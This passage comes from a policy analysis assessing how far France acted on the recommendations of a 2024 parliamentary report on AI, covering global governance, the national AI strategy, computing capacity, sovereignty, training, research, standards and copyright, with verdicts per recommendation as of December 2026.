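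Sabatou had recommended the UN partly because he thought that regulating too early handicapped French companies and that the EU was not necessarily the best level for regulation. If Narassiguin was right about the timing, waiting for the UN would mean no binding rules for years. The two rapporteurs agreed on the UN, but Sabatou saw it as an alternative to European law, while Narassiguin said it was compatible with a European approach.

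A good argument for involving the UN is that most developing countries have no seat at the OECD or the G7. Guterres, in a speech published on the UN website, complained that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few". The United States and China each led a successful General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, which shows that they could accept non-binding UN texts. A binding regime is much harder to achieve. The United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe treaty only after negotiators had let each country decide whether to apply it to private companies. In February 2025 the United States would not sign even the non-binding Paris declaration.

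The agency's proposed functions also fit together poorly. The rapporteurs cite *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, which discusses four kinds of body: one to build scientific consensus, one to set and monitor standards, one to spread access to AI and one to do safety research. A scientific body needs independence from governments, while a regulator needs their consent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, warns that such institutions lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

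The scientific panel was the realistic part of the idea, but it has not had the effect on priorities that the rapporteurs wanted. They had hoped to move governance to the UN and to spend less time on catastrophic risks. When Xinhua reported the panel's first findings, Bengio, one of its two chairs, was saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

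### Recommendation 3: regulating every stage of AI

The third recommendation is that the summit begin a global framework that takes account of each stage in the making and use of AI. It draws on the OECD, which divides a system into its context, input data, model, and tasks and outputs. A bank's lending system, for instance, operates in a sensitive context and uses personal data, which a regulator who looked only at the model would miss. If the model is a neural network, the bank may also be unable to explain to a customer why it refused a loan.

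The OECD's scheme is useful as a checklist but less useful for measurement. When the rapporteurs looked at the OECD's catalogue of 104 metrics, 78 concerned performance, one concerned safety, and none concerned accountability or human well-being. The recommendation also conflicts with other things the rapporteurs said. They found a law with two layers too complex, then proposed rules that would deal separately with design, training, fine-tuning and use. Three of those four stages concern the technology itself, which Sabatou said lawmakers should not regulate directly.

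The recommendation would count as done if the participants had started work on such a common framework. The closest result is the map of governance needs by Singh and Verdier's working group, which brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Founding members also launched a platform for public-interest AI, partly to "decrease fragmentation" between existing initiatives, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. The platform may reduce fragmentation, but it also adds to the number of initiatives.

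This recommendation is "partly done", because a map is a first step towards a framework. The report cannot have prompted the work, because the working group met for seven months before the summit and so must have started in the summer of 2024, before the report was published.

### Recommendation 4: a European programme

The report recommended that France use the summit to announce a cooperation programme with at least Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain. The rapporteurs said that such an approach had been discussed since 2017 without any concrete result. But their own chapter on Europe describes EuroHPC, a partnership that has paid for shared supercomputers since 2018, a call for "AI factories" in September 2024, and a package for generative AI that the Commission expected to bring in about four billion euros by 2027. A separate consortium works on models for European languages.

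They wanted a smaller group with a distinct European approach to AI, based on ethics and attention to long-term consequences. They did not say what the group would build, who would pay or how it would differ in practice from the EU programmes. They also disagreed about the model. Sabatou cited Airbus as proof that these countries could succeed together, while Narassiguin told the same meeting that an "Airbus de l'IA" made little sense when the technology was changing so fast. She preferred to support many organisations, public and private.

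The five governments announced no such programme in Paris. The Commission announced new investment there, but for the whole EU. The recommendation was specifically for an announcement at the summit, so the verdict is "not done".

### Recommendation 5: a deputy and a senator on the steering committee

In the last recommendation, the rapporteurs asked the government to put one deputy and one senator on the committee preparing the summit, to make it more democratic, and offered their own help. It is not clear whether any member of parliament obtained a seat.

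The request came too late to make much difference. Macron had already appointed Anne Bouverot as his special envoy for the summit, the organisers had settled the five themes, and the governance group had been meeting for about four months. Two members appointed the day after the vote could have questioned the organisers and reported back to their colleagues, but they would have had little time to change the programme. Parliament would have had a better chance of adding education and digital sovereignty if it had made the request before the themes were chosen.

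## The thirteen recommendations for French policy and what the government did

The other thirteen recommendations concern French policy. They are based on a harsh assessment of the national AI strategy that Macron launched in 2018 and on some comparisons of money and computing power that need correcting.

### A strategy "sans pilote"

In its first phase, from 2018 to 2022, the strategy paid for four research institutes, university chairs, doctorates and the supercomputer Jean Zay near Paris. Three people served in turn as national coordinator, and the post was vacant twice, for about four months and later for about six. The coordinator was first based in the prime minister's digital directorate and moved in 2020 to the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, with a very small team. The rapporteurs write that the coordinator had no real authority and that the strategy, still "sans pilote"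 (without a pilot), shifted with the president's announcements.

Much of this came from the Cour des comptes, whose 2023 audit ranked France tenth in the world for AI publications but 44th of 47 countries relative to GDP. Sabatou went further and told OPECST that France had kept falling behind since 2018, but his own report says the strategy had mainly stopped France from falling further behind, at least in the fields it covered.

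The Cour des comptes, France's national audit body, returned to the subject in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which supports the criticism of how the strategy was steered. More than twenty bodies had shared the running of the first phase, and officials had gradually stopped tracking its indicators and struggled to reconstruct what they had spent. The best estimate is just under 1.3 billion euros out of a planned 1.5 billion, with none of the 128 million meant for higher education courses below doctoral level spent. The auditors judged the results more favourably. France rose from 13th to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, although a ranking can't show how much of the rise came from the strategy.

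Sabatou also contrasted the 27 billion euros over five years that the AI Commission had proposed with Macron's 400 million for the nine centres of excellence. The two sums cover different things, since the Commission's total included 7.7 billion for semiconductors and 5.5 billion for digital public services. A fairer comparison is with the strategy's whole second phase, for which the state budgeted just under 1.1 billion euros over 2023–2025. That is about 350 million a year, roughly a fifteenth of the 5.4 billion a year the Commission proposed.

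### How large is the computing gap?

The rapporteurs compare Jean Zay with Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI. After an extension due by the end of 2024, Jean Zay would have 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 processors, while Colossus had 100,000. The report also gives each machine's speed in petaflops (millions of billions of calculations a second), and these figures produce a much smaller gap:

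By H100 processors: 100,000 ÷ 1,456 ≈ 69

By petaflops: 3,400 ÷ 125.9 ≈ 27

Older processors in Jean Zay explain only part of the difference. The rest comes from using two different speeds for the same chip, Nvidia's H100. Colossus's 3,400 petaflops equal 34 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) per H100. Jean Zay had 36.85 petaflops before the extension, so its new chips must supply the other 89, or about 61 teraflops each. Nvidia publishes two peak speeds for high-precision arithmetic on the H100, one for its general circuits and a higher one for circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. The rapporteurs seem to have used the lower figure for Colossus and the higher one for Jean Zay.

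At 61 teraflops a chip, Colossus would reach about 6,100 petaflops, or 49 times Jean Zay's performance. The gap is therefore much larger than the ratio of 1 to 27 suggests. Even a factor of 49 is low, because Musk had announced that Colossus would double in size within months.

Colossus trains one company's models, while Jean Zay gives many research teams cheap or free computing time. The Cour des comptes found that requests exceeded Jean Zay's capacity after every extension, so researchers needed more. But the strategy could never realistically have matched Colossus. At the rapporteurs' price of 30,000 to 70,000 dollars a chip, 100,000 H100s would cost between three and seven billion dollars, several times the budget of the strategy's second phase.

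### Industry and sovereignty (recommendation 6)

The sixth recommendation calls for an autonomous French or European industry along the whole AI value chain. Sabatou and colleagues don't expect this industry to rival those of the United States or China, but argue that a good AI at home is better than a very good one abroad. They cite an October 2024 study by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that Europe led in only one segment, chip-etching machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. European firms were still competitive in designing models and applications, but had less than 5% of the market in chip design, chip manufacturing and cloud infrastructure.

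Sabatou and Narassiguin disagreed over sovereignty, and the words "French or European" cover both positions. Sabatou argued that France could build its own industry, citing its high-speed trains and nuclear power stations. He said people would also call nuclear power impossible if the country were starting on it in 2024. Narassiguin wanted France to work within a European effort and choose niches in which it could be the best. She had seen the Dutch do this after they concluded that they couldn't compete with OpenAI or Nvidia. Her suggestions included low-power processors, data storage, and specialised models for fields such as health.

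Sabatou's examples are weaker than they seem, because state-owned companies bought the trains and the reactors, which guaranteed the manufacturers a customer at home. A maker of AI chips needs a world market, and its product is out of date within a few years. Piednoir also reminded the rapporteurs of the "désastre" at Atos, the French computing group that had lost its leading position.

Mistral AI offers some support to both of them. Sabatou can say that a French company builds its own general-purpose LLMs, which are not a niche product. In results that the Assemblée nationale (2026) published in May, Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, was the second most used AI tool, behind ChatGPT but ahead of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Most of those who chose it did so for sovereignty rather than performance. That suggests some demand for a good French AI, though one group of users is weak evidence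 about the wider market. Narassiguin can answer that Mistral runs on processors from Nvidia, an American company, and that its largest shareholder since September 2025 has been the Dutch company ASML, which invested 1.3 billion euros.

Bloom, an earlier French model produced by publicly funded research, performed about as well as GPT-3, but nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT. The Cour des comptes blamed the lack of strong governance that could have brought in companies and enough money. In this case, the gap in the value chain came after the research stage.

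On infrastructure, the government has mostly tried to attract foreign investors. Around the Paris summit, it announced 109 billion euros of investment, most of it private. Some of the largest pledges came from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the AI minister, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted that figure with the auditors' findings. Foreign investment can pay for data centres in France, but it doesn't give France control of the companies that own them.

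Moving away from foreign suppliers can be slow, as the French health data platform shows. It launched in 2020 on an American company's cloud. The government promised to move it to a European one within two years but missed that deadline. In July 2025 the government announced a tender for sovereign hosting of a copy of the main database, to open in summer 2026. At a hearing of an Assemblée nationale committee of inquiry, a member quoted the auditors' view that France's ambition for digital sovereignty "peine à être satisfaite" (is struggling to be met).

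The recommendation is "partly done", because France has companies that make models and applications but still depends on others for chips and much of its cloud computing. Narassiguin's approach looks more realistic for chips and cloud computing. The next French supercomputer, Alice Recoque, is a European project with Dutch participation, and the auditors advise France to expand its computing power with the EU and set a "realistic" ambition for chips.

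### Objectives, steering and evaluation (recommendations 7, 8 and 18)

Recommendation 7 asks for a real public policy with objectives, resources and tools to monitor it. The rapporteurs say the strategy had none of these, which is an exaggeration, because officials adopted four indicators in 2024, with targets for 2025 and 2030. One target was to raise the number of people with a state-funded AI qualification from 50,000 to 400,000. Another was to raise the share of companies with more than ten employees that use custom AI from 7% to 20%.

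The criticism of evaluation was stronger, because the government launched the second phase without evaluating the first. By 30 June 2025 it had committed 830 million of the second phase's 1,055 million euros and paid out 289 million, or 27% of the budget. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) reported more than 2.5 billion euros "investis" (invested) since 2018, close to the 2.58 billion that the state had planned for the two phases. By the auditors' count, the state had committed only about 2.1 billion even by mid-2025.

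In the same recommendation, the rapporteurs tell the government to abandon its "Start-up Nation" policy in favour of digital sovereignty. The government hasn't done so, and one of its four indicators is how much money French start-ups raise. The number of AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000. The rapporteurs call the policy elitist and badly suited to the country, but they don't explain how France would build an autonomous industry without start-ups. Overall, recommendation 7 is "partly done".

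In recommendation 8, the rapporteurs ask for AI policy to be steered at the highest level, with the coordinator attached to the prime minister. An interministerial committee on AI met on 6 February 2025, ten weeks after the Office's vote, and the strategy's third phase began that month. The report mentions Clara Chappaz as secretary of state for AI, and by the time of the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025) she had risen one rank to minister delegate. But when Valentin wrote his question, the AI minister still came under the economy ministry. In November 2025, the Cour des comptes was still asking for a dedicated secretariat to strengthen coordination between ministries.

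This is also "partly done". Attaching the coordinator to the prime minister might not have been enough anyway, since the first coordinator already worked in one of the prime minister's services. A coordinator also needs staff and some power over the budget.

The last recommendation, number 18, would have the Office itself regularly monitor and evaluate government policy on AI. The deputies Pradal and Rambaud (2024) had proposed much the same nine months earlier in *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative*. The Office held its follow-up hearing in April 2026 on its own initiative, and Piednoir presented it as a continuation of the 2024 report. This is the clearest link between the report and any later decision. But the hearing dealt mainly with the technology and its uses, and the auditors, not the Office, examined the strategy's budgets and results. The recommendation is therefore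 "partly done".

### Training, work and social dialogue (recommendations 9, 10 and 11)

The rapporteurs wanted large training programmes for pupils, students, workers and the general public, modelled on Finland's. They also wanted the state to promote a "plutôt optimiste" (rather optimistic) view of AI like Yann LeCun's. Teaching people how AI works is sensible, but a public course shouldn't take one side in a scientific dispute, especially when LeCun's expectation of a slowdown soon proved wrong.

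Training was one of the strategy's worst failures. The state cancelled a 77-million-euro research programme on digital education after two years of preparation, even though the prime minister had announced it. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes wrote that France was still behind in adapting initial and continuing education to AI, and that essential work on schools and universities had yet to be designed. The education ministry did introduce short online AI courses for some secondary pupils from autumn 2025. For the general public, Macron promised 10 million euros in May 2024, partly for local discussions called "Cafés IA". *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), a committee report from July 2026, was still examining how AI was changing education. Recommendation 9 is "partly done", but the few online lessons fall far short of the Finnish model.

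Recommendation 10, also "partly done", concerns continuing training for workers and regular studies of AI's effects on jobs, inequality and thinking. The main response was *Osez l’IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a government plan of July 2025 that aims to train 15 million working people by 2030. Its network of AI "ambassadors" helps companies that don't know where to begin. Companies needed more help adopting AI, since the second phase had set aside only 10 million euros for this, 1% of its budget. LaborIA, a laboratory that the labour ministry runs with Inria, already studied AI at work, but the auditors still wanted the state to anticipate changes in the job market better.

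In recommendation 11, the rapporteurs proposed talks between employers, unions and the state, possibly as a national conference or "Grenelle de l'IA", and discussions inside companies. The AI Commission had made a similar proposal. It is not clear whether the government has organised a national conference, so we cannot say firmly whether it followed the recommendation. The rapporteurs hoped the talks would dispel myths about AI. That is a narrow purpose for a negotiation, because workers who understand the technology may still disagree with their employer about who should benefit from it.

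### The AI ecosystem, research and standards (recommendations 12 to 15)

In recommendation 12, the rapporteurs called for regional centres that bring together universities, research institutes and companies. Macron's nine centres of excellence, in places such as Grenoble, Toulouse, Nice and Rennes, do much of this. They were already under way, although the state had cut their planned funding from 450 to 360 million euros and their contracts from seven years to five. The auditors considered the network of researchers, companies and investors one of the strategy's main achievements, but found that the strategy had neglected the regions and the general public. This supports the rapporteurs' complaint that official efforts reached too few people.

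Recommendation 13, the most specific of the thirteen, is that the government renew Confiance.ai, a programme that ended in 2024, or quickly replace it. Companies and public laboratories had used it to develop methods and software for AI in critical systems, for instance in energy, transport and defence. The rapporteurs call it cheap and effective. The state paid 15 million euros over four years, but the whole budget was 45 million, so a renewal on the same scale would also need 30 million from other sources.

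The rapporteurs then compare the annual cost with the AI Commission's spending plan, which they now put at 37 billion euros instead of 27 billion, and say that Confiance.ai represented 1% of it. The correct calculation is:

3.75 million ÷ 5,400 million ≈ 0.07%

Their mistake weakens their own case, because the programme cost far less in relative terms than they claimed. They give weaker evidence that it worked, citing only the programme's own website. The Cour des comptes credits it with more than a hundred software components at various stages of maturity, but that doesn't show how many companies use them.

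Some former partners have since formed the European Trustworthy AI Association to continue the work. In early 2025 the government linked existing public bodies to create INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA tests models, but it doesn't replace a programme that helps engineers put reliable models into trains or power stations, so the recommendation is "partly done".

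In recommendation 14, Sabatou and colleagues ask for more public research across disciplines and into a wider range of technologies than the Transformer alone. Support was already under way, since higher education and research had 688 million euros, about two thirds of the second phase's budget, but the advice about variety remains useful. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), Gerbeau of Inria praised the report's warning about technological dependence and said that methods needing less data and computing power would reduce it. Jean Ponce also supported more public research, but rejected the claim that industry dominates the field, calling it false for computer vision and robotics. He accepted that universities struggle to get the computing power for LLMs.

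Recommendation 15 calls for Afnor and Cofrac, the French accreditation body, to be more involved in technical standards. The rapporteurs also consider it unacceptable for European countries to send experts from American or Chinese companies to standards committees. The state had already funded an Afnor programme to bring more French companies into this work. It is unclear whether the government has given either body more money since the vote or persuaded its partners to choose other experts.

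### French-language data and copyright (recommendations 16 and 17)

The rapporteurs want sovereign control over French cultural data, including the archives of the national library and INA, the national broadcasting archive. They also want datasets for training models in French and regional languages such as Breton and Occitan. They cite Spain as an example, which has had a national plan for its languages since 2022.

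The two aims can conflict, because if France keeps its archives for French developers, the American models that most people use will have less high-quality French material in their training data. The second phase had already funded shared digital resources for generative AI and a European consortium for language technology. In November 2025 the auditors still called for better access to data and more sovereign storage. Recommendation 16 is "partly done", mostly through projects that began before the report.

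Recommendation 17 asks the government to prepare a copyright reform that would balance the interests of AI developers and the authors whose works they use for training, and settle the legal status of works made with AI. The rapporteurs leave most of the detail to the 33 recommendations by Pradal and Rambaud. They suggest debating a "neighbouring right", like the one that lets newspapers claim payment from online platforms. They also suggest "machine unlearning", a technique for updating a model as if it had never been trained on certain data, though an author would find it hard to check that a book's influence had been removed.

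France can do only part of this alone, because a 2019 EU directive lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data analysis unless the owner objects, and a French law cannot remove that exception. French lawmakers have more freedom to change the rules on proof. Authors rarely know what is in a developer's training data, so they can't easily show that it includes their work.

A Sénat mission on AI and creative work took up this problem in 2025, and senators introduced a bill that December. Under the bill, if there is evidence that a developer probably used a work, the court would presume that it did unless the developer proves otherwise. This would help authors in court, but it doesn't set a price for their work or decide who owns a picture made with AI. Recommendation 17 is "partly done".

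| No. | What the rapporteurs asked for | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | An autonomous French or European AI industry | Partly done |
| 7 | Objectives, resources and evaluation | Partly done |
| 8 | Steering under the prime minister | Partly done |
| 9 | AI training for pupils, students and the public | Partly done |
| 10 | Continuing training and studies of AI's effects | Partly done |
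| 11 | A national social dialogue | Unclear |
| 12 | Regional centres for the AI ecosystem | Already under way |
| 13 | Confiance.ai or an equivalent | Partly done |
| 14 | Support for varied public research | Already under way |
| 15 | A stronger French role in standards | Unclear |
| 16 | Control of cultural data and French-language datasets | Partly done |
| 17 | Preparation of a copyright reform | Partly done |
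| 18 | Regular monitoring by the Office | Partly done |
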